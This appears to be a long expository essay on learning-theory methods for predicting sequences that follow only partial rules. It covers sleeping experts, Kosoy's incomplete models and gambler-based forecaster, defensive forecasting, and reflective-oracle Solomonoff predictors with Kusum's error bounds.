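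The same reasoning covers rules that give probabilities instead of certain predictions, which the 2011 theorem about normalised M did not cover. Suppose a rule of prior weight w gives the true probability of each patterned bit given the past. Then the mixture's expected loss at each patterned position is at least the rule's, and the total expected excess is at most ln(1/w). By a standard inequality, the squared differences between the mixture's forecasts and the true probabilities add up to at most half of that in expectation, or about 3.5 for w = 1/1000. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the free bits after reading the forecasts.

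Unlike normalised M, M_on requires specifying in advance which bits are inputs and which are labels. Online classification tasks already make this division, so M_on is the more natural choice there. It also suits an agent that chooses its own actions and doesn't need to predict them. Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, uses M_on to model its environment.

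### What abstaining rules cannot express

Kosoy points out that the repeated-bit problem is a special case of sleeping experts if one cares only about the next observation. A specialist can abstain, but whenever it makes a forecast, it must give a complete distribution for the next observation, and some partial rules don't supply one.

In one of Kosoy's examples, each observation is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the rule is that it is odd. A specialist for this rule has to divide its probability between 1 and 3, say equally. Suppose the observation is always 1, and a rival gives probability 0.9 to 1 and 0.05 to each of 0 and 2. The specialist loses one bit per observation and the rival loses only 0.152, so the mixture settles on the rival and keeps giving a probability of 0.1 to even numbers. This is the original failure, but with the free choice inside a single observation. In this example, one could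 repair it by writing each number as two bits, with the odd-or-even bit first. The rule then determines one bit completely, and a specialist can abstain on the other.

Kosoy's other example cannot be repaired this way. Each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and the rule is that each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a noisy sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. If the process is in state 0, for example, the readings 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The rule restricts the forecast at every position but never determines it, so there is no position where a specialist could take its forecast directly from the rule.

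Specialists also provide no guarantee for forecasts more than one bit ahead. Suppose one specialist always forecasts 0 at even positions, and another wakes only after a free 1 and then forecasts a patterned 1. Each has a weight of 1/2, and the mixture forecasts 1/2 at the odd positions, where both are asleep. If every bit is 0, the second specialist never wakes and never loses weight. The mixture predicts each patterned bit with certainty once it has seen the free bit before it. Before seeing that free bit, it gives a probability of 1/2 to a free 1, after which the specialists would disagree. Its probability that the coming patterned bit will be 0 is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and it stays at 3/4 forever. This is consistent with the bound, which counts only the losses on histories that occur.

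## A partial rule as a set of distributions, and a forecaster that learns it

Incomplete models can express rules that specialists cannot, and they also apply to bits beyond the next one. Kosoy proved in 2017 that a single forecaster can learn every true model in a countable family of incomplete models.

### Every distribution that obeys the rule

An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, where convex means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, also require the set to be nonempty and closed, where closed means that it contains every limit of its members. In the simplest case, a single bit, a complete model gives the probability of a 1 as one number, such as 0.4, while an incomplete model gives an interval, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Kosoy and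 Pathak trace the idea to Levi, who called such sets credal sets, and to Walley, who built a general theory of imprecise probability around them.

For the rule that each even bit repeats the bit before it, the set is

C = all distributions μ with μ(x01) = μ(x10) = 0 for every string x of even length.

Each new pair must be 00 or 11. C contains the copy model from the first section, a version of it whose coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, and the machine that prints 1100 over and over forever. For each infinite sequence that obeys the rule, C also contains the distribution that gives that sequence probability 1. There are uncountably many of these distributions, and most are uncomputable.

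An average of distributions in the set is also in the set. One example is the average of the copy model and a machine that prints only 1s, with a weight of 1/2 on each.

| First two bits | Copy model | Only 1s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |

The average gives probability 0 to 01 and 10 as the first pair, so the first pair follows the rule. The same is true of every later pair, whatever the weights, because a weighted average of zeros is zero.

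The average is still a single distribution, so it gives a definite forecast for every free bit. It gives the first bit a probability of 3/4 of being 1, and raises this to 5/6 for the third bit if the first two are both 1. Other weights would change these probabilities, but each free bit would still get only one. The set C allows every probability from 0 to 1 for a free bit and only one value for a patterned bit, and no average over C can express that difference.

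*A simple explanation of incomplete models*, an informal post on the Alignment Forum, applies this to combining expert advice. A stage magician flips coins, using one trick for the odd flips and another for the even flips. Ten friends each offer a forecast. One of them knows the odd trick, and another may know the even one. Bayes' rule works if the hypotheses cover all 100 ways to choose one friend for the odd flips and one for the even flips. It can fail with only 20 hypotheses, each of which follows one friend on half of the flips and guesses 50:50 on the rest. Because 50:50 is itself a forecast, the hypothesis that follows the right friend on the odd flips can lose weight on the even flips, as model A did on the free bits. With six kinds of flip there would be a million combinations, but only 60 incomplete models, each of which follows one friend on one kind of flip and allows anything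 on the others. The post leaves open how to combine incomplete models into a forecast.

### Models that are true together

An incomplete model is true if it contains the distribution that generates the data. Any number of incomplete models can be true at once, but only one complete model can. If a fair coin picks the free bits and the repeat rule holds, the source belongs to C. It also belongs to the set of distributions in which every odd bit is a fair flip, and to a set larger than C in which only the first two bits have to match. The set containing only the copy model is also true, so a complete model can be treated as an incomplete model with one member.

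The set of all distributions is at the other extreme. It is true whatever the source, but it excludes nothing, so it gives no information about any bit. A smaller set is more informative but more likely to be false.

The sets can also combine probabilities with complete ignorance. For example, a set could contain every distribution in which each even bit repeats the bit before it with probability at least 0.99, whatever came earlier. This leaves the odd bits unconstrained and allows occasional errors in the even bits. Kosoy describes incomplete models as a hybrid of ordinary probability and Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that one cannot express as a probability.

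### One forecaster for a whole family

In Kosoy's paper, a forecaster is a function F that takes the bits seen so far and returns a distribution over infinite sequences that start with those bits. A Bayesian mixture is one example, since it conditions a fixed distribution on the data, but a forecaster doesn't have to obtain each forecast by conditioning the previous one.

Let H be a countable family of incomplete models. For each model C in H, let C(x) contain the members of C conditioned on the string x, together with the limits of such distributions. If C is the set for the repeat rule and x is 110, for example, then C(x) contains every distribution that starts with 1100 and obeys the rule from there on. By Kosoy's Theorem 1, there is a forecaster F such that, for every C in H and every μ in C,

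dₙ(F(x₁…xₙ), C(x₁…xₙ)) → 0 as n → ∞, with μ-probability 1.

Here dₙ is a distance between distributions, and the distance to a set is the distance to its nearest members. The same forecaster works for the whole family. Its forecasts almost surely converge to every model that contains the true source.

The family H is countable, but its members can be uncountable sets. The single set C therefore includes a source for every possible sequence of free bits, which no countable class of complete models can do.

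This also makes the guarantee stronger than it was for the copy model, where "almost surely" allowed exceptions on individual sequences. For each sequence that obeys the rule, C contains a distribution that gives that sequence probability 1. The theorem holds almost surely under that distribution, so it must hold on that sequence.

Free bits that depend on the forecasts need no separate treatment. Since F is a fixed function of the past bits, an adversary who responds to the forecasts is also following some function of the past bits, perhaps with added randomness. This produces a single distribution over sequences, which belongs to C if the patterned bits obey the rule, however the adversary chooses the free bits.

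In an earlier example, adding one hypothesis that predicted the free bits perfectly stopped a Bayesian mixture from learning the rule. Adding a hypothesis to H may change the forecaster, but Kosoy's theorem still covers every model that was already there. The theorem doesn't require anything to be computable, so it also covers rules that no program can decide, though the forecaster may then be uncomputable too. These include rules that abstain by running forever, which Lattimore and colleagues could not say whether normalised M learns.

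### Distances that keep pace with the sequence

The theorem compares distributions using the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a function's expected values under them, over all numerical functions of the sequence whose greatest absolute value and steepest rate of change add up to at most 1.

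The rate of change depends on how the distance between two sequences is defined. A common definition halves the distance for each bit on which the sequences agree before they first differ. This would make the theorem trivial, because every forecaster would converge to every model that the data had not contradicted. After 20 bits, any two sequences that match the data are within about one millionth of each other, so a forecast that the next pair will certainly break the rule would be within about one millionth of a forecast that it will certainly obey it.

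Kosoy avoids this by rescaling the distance after each bit, so that the next bit always counts fully. Two sequences are at distance 1 if they first differ at the next bit, 1/2 if they first differ one bit later, 1/4 if two bits later, and so on. A forecaster that keeps mispredicting the next patterned bit therefore stays far from C.

For the repeat rule, convergence can be expressed in ordinary probabilities. After an even number of bits, let a function equal 1 if the next pair breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. If two sequences of future bits give this function different values, they differ somewhere in their first two bits, so they are at least 1/2 apart. The function's rate of change is therefore at most 2, and its greatest value is 1, so the two add up to at most 3. Every member of C gives the function an expected value of 0, so a forecast within a distance d of C gives the next pair a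 probability of at most 3d of breaking the rule.

By the same calculation, the probability that the pair k places after the next one breaks the rule is at most (1 + 2^(2k+1)) × d. If d is one in a million, this bound is three in a million for the next pair and about 0.002 for the pair five places after it. For any fixed k, the forecast probability that the pair matches tends to 1 as d tends to 0.

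Kosoy's distance gives less and less weight to distant bits, so a forecaster can converge in this distance and still remain unsure forever about an event such as "some later pair will break the rule". By contrast, a Bayesian mixture in the realizable case converges in total variation, which means that the probabilities of all events, including this one, converge together. One can choose a different scale, such as one that counts the next thousand bits equally, but the forecaster depends on the choice. Kosoy suggests treating this choice as a decision about how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable.

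Even for the next two bits, the theorem guarantees more than specialists do. On the earlier sequence of 0s, a mixture of two specialists never became sure of a patterned bit before seeing the free bit. One rule was that every even bit is 0, and the other was that a 1 follows every free 1. Written as sets, both rules are true of this sequence, the second because there are no free 1s. A forecaster that satisfies the theorem must make the probability of the pair 11 tend to 0 because of the first rule, and the probability of 10 tend to 0 because of the second. It therefore learns that the free bit will be 0, although neither rule alone restricts the free bits.

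The theorem also covers the two examples that specialists could not express directly. If the rule is that every observation is odd, the forecast probability of an even number tends to 0. For the noisy sensor, the forecast probability of each reading is at least 0.1 in the limit.

### A price at which nobody gains

Kosoy's forecaster works like a bookmaker setting prices for a group of gamblers. Suppose the free bit has just come up 1. Clara always bets on the repeat rule, so she expects another 1, and Otto always bets on the opposite rule, so he expects a 0. Clara has 3 units of money and Otto has 1. The forecaster announces a price p, its probability that the next bit is 1, and trades tickets at that price. Each ticket pays 1 unit if the next bit is 1 and nothing otherwise.

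Both gamblers have told the forecaster how their orders will depend on the price. Clara will buy 3 × (1 − p) tickets and Otto will sell p tickets, so each trades more when the price is further from the value they expect. At a price of 0.6, Clara would want 1.2 tickets and Otto would offer 0.6. The forecaster would have to supply the other 0.6 tickets, and would lose 0.24 units if the bit were 1. To avoid this risk, it sets the price so that the orders balance, which requires 3 × (1 − p) = p. The price is therefore 0.75, and each gambler trades 0.75 tickets.

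| Next bit | Clara | Otto | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gains 0.1875 | loses 0.1875 | 0 |
| 0 | loses 0.5625 | gains 0.5625 | 0 |

If the bit is 1, Clara has 3.1875 units and Otto has 0.8125. If they trade the same way at the next patterned position, the forecaster gives the repeated bit a probability equal to Clara's share of the money, about 0.797. As long as the rule holds, this probability reaches about 0.927 after ten pairs and 0.990 after a hundred. The free bits don't affect it because neither gambler bets on them.

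Clara's gain in each round is her money times the square of the forecaster's error, which is the probability it gave to the wrong bit. She always has at least 3 units and can never win more than Otto's 1 unit, so the squared errors add up to at most 1/3. Because this limit holds however long the sequence is, the errors must shrink to zero.

This is slower than Bayes' rule because the gamblers risk only part of their money. If both bet everything, the balancing price would still be 0.75, but Clara would win all of Otto's money after one repeated bit, just as a Bayesian mixture gives no weight to a rule after one wrong prediction.

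Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved in *Defensive Forecasting* that a suitable price exists for any single bit. They combine all the gamblers into one player, Skeptic, who announces the number of tickets S(p) he will buy at each price p. (A negative number means he sells.) If S(p) is 0 at some price, Forecaster chooses that price. If Skeptic would buy at every price, Forecaster chooses 1, and if he would sell at every price, Forecaster chooses 0. Skeptic cannot gain in any of these cases, whichever bit follows.

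The proof requires S to be continuous, so that it cannot change from positive to negative without passing through 0. Suppose Skeptic buys one ticket whenever the price is below 0.5 and sells one whenever it is 0.5 or more, so no price makes his order zero. If the next bit is always 1 after a price below 0.5 and 0 after any other price, he gains at least half a unit every round. Vovk and colleagues trace this sequence to Dawid, who used it to show that no forecasting method is well calibrated on every sequence. If Skeptic has to change gradually from buying to selling between 0.49 and 0.51, the forecaster can choose the price in that range at which Skeptic does neither.

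Kosoy needs to price bets whose payoff can differ for each infinite sequence x, so the forecast is a distribution μ over whole sequences. Gamblers pay a bet's expected value under μ, which is a fair price if the forecast is correct. Kosoy shows that, for any continuous bet, some μ gives probability only to sequences on which the bet pays the most. The bet's price under that μ equals its greatest possible payoff. When μ is chosen this way for the gamblers' combined bet, together they cannot gain on any sequence.

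Such a μ exists by a fixed-point argument. Any distribution sets prices, and at those prices some sequences pay the gamblers most. Moving all the probability to those sequences can change the prices, which may change which sequences pay most. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that some distribution already gives all its probability to the sequences that pay most at its own prices. Clara and Otto's price of 0.75 is an example, since at that price their combined bet pays the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1.

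### From bets to convergence

Even if the gamblers together gain nothing, one could become infinitely rich while another loses without limit. Kosoy prevents this with budgets, scaling down any bet that could take a gambler's losses beyond a budget b. Each gambler plays with the budgets 1, 2, 3 and so on at the same time, and the version with budget b has weight 1/b³. The kth gambler's bets also have an overall weight of 1/k².

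With these weights, the gamblers' total losses cannot exceed π⁴/36, or about 2.71 units. Together the gamblers gain nothing, so each one's winnings must come from the others' losses. The tenth gambler has weight 1/100, so it can win at most about 271 units with these budgeted bets. Therefore, any gambler whose losses are bounded can make only a bounded profit, even if the family of gamblers is infinite.

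The remaining task is to find gamblers who would make an unlimited profit if the forecasts stayed away from a true model. For the repeat rule, betting that the next pair will match is enough, because this bet wins on every sequence that obeys the rule. In general, a gambler needs a bet that is favourable whichever member of the set is the true source, which is why the sets must be convex.

In the single-bit model where the probability of a 1 lies between 0.3 and 0.45, a gambler can sell tickets if the forecaster's price is 0.6. A ticket is worth at most 0.45 on average under any distribution in the set, so each sale has an expected profit of at least 0.15. If the set instead contained only the values 0.2 and 0.8, and the price were 0.5, buying would be favourable at 0.8 and selling at 0.2, so no bet would be favourable at both. Any convex set that contains both values also contains 0.5, so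 the gambler doesn't need to bet against that price.

The Hahn–Banach separation theorem extends this to distributions over sequences by separating a forecast outside a convex set from everything in the set. For a forecast at distance r from the model and a chosen tolerance ε, Kosoy obtains a bet whose payoffs are at most r − ε and whose expected profit is at least ½(r − ε)r under every distribution in the model. If r is 0.2 and ε is 0.1, the payoffs are at most 0.1 and the expected profit is at least 0.01. When the forecast is within ε of the model, the gambler does not bet.

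The gambler can still lose money because the source may be random, but the expected profit is always at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. Kosoy uses the theory of martingales (models of fortunes in fair games) to show that the gambler's losses are bounded with probability 1, and that the profit would be infinite if the total size of the bets were infinite. To avoid having too many bets open at once, the gambler waits to bet again until the best and worst possible results of the earlier bets differ by at most 1 unit.

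The forecaster's prices rule out an infinite profit, so the total size of the gambler's bets must be finite. The bets therefore shrink to zero, even though from some point on the gambler has no large bets outstanding and is free to bet at every step. This can happen only if, for every number greater than the tolerance ε, the forecast's distance from the model eventually stays below that number. Each model has one gambler for each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the distance tends to zero. A countable family of models needs only countably many gamblers, and one forecaster can set prices for all of them.

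### Logical induction and defensive forecasting

Kosoy took the construction mainly from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% is a price of 50 cents. Their criterion is that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. They show that a computable market can meet this criterion, and Kosoy modelled the result about countable families of gamblers on that theorem.

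The criterion has many consequences because some trader can profit from each failure of reasoning. For example, *Logical Induction* (2016), the longer account of the method, shows that the price of every statement converges. If a price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy at the lower one and sell at the higher one forever. The trader's orders must change gradually between the two levels, because the method doesn't allow discontinuous thresholds. Kosoy's gamblers exploit a forecaster's failure to respect a true incomplete model in the same way.

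An earlier post, *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017), matched the parts of the two constructions one by one. The part of logical induction that finds balancing prices became the fixed-point lemma, the part that limits each trader's losses became the budgets, and the part that combines all the traders became the weighted sum. Both the post and the later paper dropped all computational requirements. In exchange, the method could forecast random observations, including real numbers, and no longer needed a formal language or a theorem prover.

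Defensive forecasting, which Vovk and colleagues introduced in 2005, had already used similar ideas. *Predictions as statements and decisions* reports a lemma that Akimichi Takemura proved in 2004, which gives the same protection against Skeptic when the next outcome can be any point of a compact metric space, such as the space of infinite binary sequences. Kosoy's paper therefore understates the earlier method when it describes the difference as one between forecasting a single bit and forecasting a whole infinite sequence of more general observations. I think the larger novelty in Kosoy's paper is that it uses convex sets to supply the gamblers and proves that their limited profits force the forecasts to converge to every true set.

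### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Clara and Otto's squared errors had an explicit limit, but that came from their particular bets on a rule that was certain. In the general proof, the total size of the bets is finite with probability 1, but Kosoy doesn't calculate how large it can be. So we can't tell from the theorem whether a learner will need a hundred bits or a billion to learn a simple rule. For a rule about single bits, the guarantee for a mixture of specialists is much more informative, since the mixture's total loss on the patterned bits is at most log₂(1/w).

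Later work gives explicit bounds for simpler kinds of sets. In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), each hypothesis lists the possible labels without giving them probabilities. One example is a car whose next position depends partly on the laws of physics and partly on the driver's choices, which are left unmodeled. The learner also answers with a set of labels, and it makes a mistake if the set leaves out the label that occurs or includes one that the true hypothesis forbids. Depending on the class of hypotheses, the best possible learner's worst-case number of mistakes in N rounds is either bounded by a constant, proportional to √N, or proportional to N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

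A finite class always has a constant mistake bound, at most one less than the number of hypotheses. With the four rules for the even bit in the previous section, a learner would make at most three mistakes. At the free positions it would answer "0 or 1", which is always correct. The next section describes explicit bounds for hypotheses that give intervals of probabilities.

Computing the prices is a separate problem. For a single bit, the forecaster can find the balancing price by binary search, as Perdomo and Recht (2025) explain in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a survey of such methods. Twenty steps locate it to within one part in a million. A distribution over long sequences has far too many probabilities for binary search, and Kosoy's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the right prices exist but gives no practical way to find them. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting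 using gamblers*, an informal post, judges the general problem intractable even for a modest number of gamblers whose bets are easy to compute.

The same post suggests that gamblers for incomplete models may be an easier case. The example of Clara and Otto shows why, because their price of 0.75 is also the value of p that minimises 3(1 − p)² + p², the sum of the squared distances from their two forecasts, weighted by their money. This function is convex, so its minimum can be found by repeatedly moving downhill. With many incomplete models, the function to minimise would be a weighted sum of convex functions of the forecast's distances from the sets. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance has corners where its slope is undefined, so the post proposes smoothing it first, but doesn't give the details or prove a bound on the running time.

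The theorem guarantees nothing about the free bits unless some true model in the family restricts them. Suppose the family contains only C, and the sequence consists entirely of 1s. A forecaster could give every free 1 a probability of 0.01 forever and still satisfy the theorem, as long as it learned that each free bit is followed by a copy. Adding every computable complete model to the family, each as a set with one member, improves the guarantee. There are only countably many of these models, so the theorem still applies. If a computable distribution generates the whole sequence, the forecasts now also converge to its probabilities for the free bits. If the free bits record which programs halt, the forecaster may predict them badly, but it still learns the repeat rule.

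## A predictor that can use its own forecasts as hypotheses

Kosoy's forecaster learns partial rules by balancing bets, and a mixture of specialists learns them because a rule keeps its weight when it makes no prediction. A Bayesian mixture of complete models would also learn a rule if its class contained a hypothesis that follows the rule at the patterned positions and copies the mixture's own forecast everywhere else.

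This hypothesis, the hybrid, has prior weight w. Like a sleeping specialist, it repeats the mixture's forecast at the free positions, so the two have equal losses there, and these cancel when their total losses are compared. On any sequence that obeys the rule, the hybrid has no loss at the patterned positions. By dominance, the mixture's total loss on the patterned bits of such a sequence is therefore at most log₂(1/w).

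For example, suppose that every even bit is 0 and that a mixture gives the four bits of 1000 the probabilities 0.9, 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The hybrid gives them 0.9, 1, 0.2 and 1. Its weight grows by a factor of 1/(0.75 × 0.8), or 5/3, and the free bits don't affect this factor. The hybrid's weight starts at w and cannot exceed 1, so its total growth is at most a factor of 1/w. This limit holds even if the free bits come from an adversary or record which programs halt.

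### Why Solomonoff's class lacks the hybrid

Solomonoff's class contains every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. The hybrid would have to be one of these, but it copies M's forecasts, and each forecast is a ratio of two numbers that a program can only approximate from below. Suppose the current estimates are 0.02 for M(x1) and 0.04 for M(x), so the forecast is 0.5. If the estimate for M(x) rises to 0.08, the forecast falls to 0.25. If the estimate for M(x1) then rises to 0.06, the forecast rises to 0.75. The estimated forecasts tend to the right value, but they can move in either direction, and their distance from it is never known. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called limit-computable. Normalised M has the same difficulty, because its forecasts are also ratios.

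This makes it doubtful that the class contains the hybrid, and the results on M's errors show that it does not. If the class contained the hybrid that copies normalised M, then for the rule "every even bit is 0", the total error on the patterned bits would have a fixed limit on every sequence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that there is no such limit.

The same problem recurs with a more powerful computer. If programs can use a halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program halts, they can calculate M's forecasts, and hence the hybrid. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) note in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that Solomonoff's predictor already needs such an oracle to avoid getting stuck on a hypothesis that runs forever. But programs that use the oracle form a larger class, and the oracle cannot determine which of those programs halt. Programs in this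 larger class again cannot calculate the predictor that dominates the class.

This follows from the diagonal argument in the first section. If programs in the class could compute the predictor's forecasts, one of them could always output the bit with the lower forecast probability, which would contradict dominance. A class that contains its own predictor must prevent this program from working.

### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

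Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way to let a predictor use its own forecasts as hypotheses. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program T print 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may toss coins and call the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

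A standard result of computability theory lets a program refer to its own source code. A program L can therefore query an oracle about whether L itself prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gave a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, but there is one consistent solution if the oracle can answer randomly.

| Chance that the oracle answers yes | Chance that L prints 1 | Answer that the definition requires |
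|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always no |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Always no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Always yes |
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |

Only the middle row is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question by tossing a fair coin.

A single oracle has to be consistent for all programs at once, including programs that query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such an oracle exists, using a fixed-point argument similar to the one used to set the prices in Kosoy's forecaster.

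### A class that contains its own predictor

Some programs still run forever without printing anything. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition in which the oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some number q between 0.3 and 0.5. The probability of a 0 is then 1 − q, so the two probabilities sum to 1. Different oracles may use different values of q.

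Another program can find q by binary search without running the first one, and twenty questions locate q to within one millionth. This second program can then output 1 with probability q. Every program therefore yields a complete model, so a list of all programs is also a list of these models. The reflective class includes every computable distribution, and its models have no missing probability, unlike the semimeasures Solomonoff had to admit to get a class that a program can list. The missing probability in those semimeasures made unnormalised M fail.

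Wyeth and colleagues showed that this class contains a predictor that dominates the whole class. They start from a mixture that gives each member a prior weight of 2^−K, where K is the length of the member's shortest description. A program can only approximate these weights from below, and they add up to less than 1, so they use a program Q that refers to itself. To forecast a bit b after the string x, Q approximates the mixture's value for xb from below and divides it by the probability that Q's own completed distribution gives to x. Q gets the second number from the oracle, so it never has to run itself. The oracle then fills in any missing probability. The result, written ξ here, is a proper distribution in the class. For every member, ξ gives each string at least 2^−K times the probability that the member gives it.

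Wyeth and colleagues wanted this predictor for game theory, where they sought a large class of strategies in which players could assign positive probability to each other's strategies while each played optimally given its own beliefs. The predictor is useful for partial rules because programs can find ξ's forecasts and copy them, so its hypothesis class contains the hybrid for any computable rule.

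The diagonal program is in the class too. It queries the oracle on whether ξ gives the next bit a probability above 1/2 of being 1, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Since ξ dominates the class, its forecasts must almost surely converge to this program's probabilities. If ξ's forecast were 0.4, the program would print 1 with probability 1, and the two probabilities would differ by 0.6. Any forecast other than 1/2 leaves a difference of more than 1/2, so from some point on the forecast must be exactly 1/2. The oracle then answers at random, and the program's probability of printing 1 converges to 1/2.

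In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant recalls having the idea behind the hybrid in November 2015, before it was published, when he noticed that hypotheses in this kind of predictor can abstain on a given day by deferring to the overall distribution. Chiang and Wyeth, in *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior*, later worked out a version in which different experts forecast different stretches of a sequence. On every sequence, the predictor's loss exceeds the experts' combined loss by at most an amount that depends on the complexity of the experts and of the schedule. For ordinary M, they proved only a weaker version, in which the experts are independent of one another.

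### Rules that give a range of probabilities

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) extends the argument from rules that predict the next bit with certainty to rules that only limit its probability. After each history, such a rule gives computable lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is 1.

| What the rule says about the next bit | Lower bound | Upper bound |
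|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| It is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is 1 with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| It is 1 with probability at least 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Each value has probability at least 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last row is a binary version of the noisy sensor, which specialists could not express. A rule may use different rows at different positions. The distributions that satisfy a rule's bounds form a convex set, so the rule is an incomplete model in Kosoy's sense.

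Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast at position t to the rule's interval, which is zero if the forecast lies inside. Kusum's Theorem 2.6 states that if the true source respects the bounds, then

E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2 / 2.

Here E is the expected value under the true source, K is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that computes both bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule or the source. Since the sum has a finite expected value, the distances tend to zero with probability 1, even if the source is uncomputable.

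The proof starts by generalising the hybrid to a clipped hypothesis. Let p be ξ's forecast of a 1. The clipped hypothesis forecasts q, the nearest number to p in the interval. If the interval is 0.5 to 0.8, for example, a forecast of 0.2 becomes 0.5, 0.9 becomes 0.8, and 0.6 stays the same. The hypothesis copies ξ wherever the rule doesn't restrict the forecast, and follows the rule wherever the interval is a single point. A program for it needs only the two bounds and fixed instructions for clipping, so by dominance ξ's total log loss exceeds that of the clipped hypothesis by at most K + C bits, or (K + C) ln 2 in natural logarithms.

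The next step shows that clipping gains something on average whenever it changes the forecast. Let r be the true probability of a 1. The expected gain at that position is

r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which is the divergence of p from the truth minus the divergence of q from the truth. Suppose p is below the interval, so that q is the lower bound and r is at least q. The first logarithm is then positive and the second negative, so the gain increases with r and is smallest when r = q. At that point it equals the divergence between q and p, which is at least 2(q − p)² by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality. The same argument works in reverse if p is above the interval.

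With p = 0.2 and the interval from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected gain is 0.223 if the true probability is 0.5, and 0.639 if it is 0.8. Pinsker's inequality guarantees an expected gain of at least 2 × 0.3² = 0.18. The clipped hypothesis does not use the true probability, but it gains in expectation at any value the rule allows.

The expected gain at each position is therefore at least 2dₜ², and the total gain is at most (K + C) ln 2. Dividing by 2 gives the theorem.

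The theorem also limits the number of large errors. Every position at which the forecast is more than ε outside the interval adds more than ε² to the sum, so the expected number of such positions is at most (K + C) ln 2 / (2ε²). If K + C were 100, the forecast would be more than 0.1 outside the interval at an expected 34.7/0.01, or about 3,466, positions at most over the whole infinite sequence. The 100 is only an illustration, because Kusum doesn't calculate C, which depends on the choice of predictor and programming language.

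### Certain rules and probabilistic ones

Corollary 2.7 covers rules that predict 0, predict 1 or abstain, like those in the 2011 theorem on normalised M. If such a rule predicts infinitely often and is always right when it does, then ξ's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1. This holds on every sequence that obeys the rule, for the same reason as in Kosoy's theorem.

For these rules, the cancellation argument gives a stronger result than the squared-error bound. The total log loss on the patterned bits is at most K + C bits on every sequence, so the errors total at most (K + C) ln 2. With K + C = 100, the errors total at most 69.3, and at most 657 of them can exceed 0.1. Lattimore and colleagues hoped to find this kind of limit for normalised M, but its total error turned out to be infinite on some sequences. The online predictor M_on has a similar limit without a reflective oracle,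 but someone must specify in advance which bits are labels. The reflective predictor doesn't need that specification, because the hybrid's program already determines when to follow the rule.

Corollary 2.8 covers rules that give a probability for each patterned bit. Suppose each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it with probability 0.7, whatever came earlier, and the odd-numbered bits record which programs halt. With probability 1, ξ's forecast that the next even-numbered bit will match tends to 0.7. In general, if a computable rule gives the true probabilities at the positions it covers, the difference between ξ's forecasts and those probabilities tends to zero at those positions.

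Lattimore and colleagues asked in 2011 whether normalised M learns probabilistic rules. Kusum answers the question only for the reflective predictor, and it remains open for normalised M. The 2011 proof cuts off a program's output at the first bit that breaks the rule. With a probabilistic rule, there may be no such bit, since even a long run of unlikely bits is possible. Kusum's argument avoids this problem because it compares forecasts and doesn't need to identify when a program goes wrong.

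An appendix extends the theorem to events in the next m bits, for any fixed m. When the next bit is free, the rule "every even bit is 0" gives probability 1 to the event that the bit after it is 0. The reflective predictor's forecast of that event therefore tends to 1 before the free bit is revealed, unlike the forecast of the earlier mixture of two specialists. The proof uses m hybrids, one for each way of dividing the sequence into blocks of m bits, so the bound is about m times as large. Kosoy's theorem covers more general sets, including rules that no program can decide, but gives no such bounds.

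The theorem guarantees nothing about a free bit whose interval runs from 0 to 1, but Kusum uses another variant of the hybrid to show that ξ is still calibrated on every sequence. For example, the positions where ξ gives a 1 a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 can be weighted so that forecasts near the ends of this range count less. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted share of 1s at these positions gets arbitrarily close to the range. If it did not, a hypothesis could shift ξ's forecasts slightly at these positions and copy ξ elsewhere, and its gain over ξ would eventually exceed the limit that dominance sets. The mixture of models A and B failed this test because it kept giving patterned 0s a probability of 0.75, although they always occurred.

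### The price of the oracle

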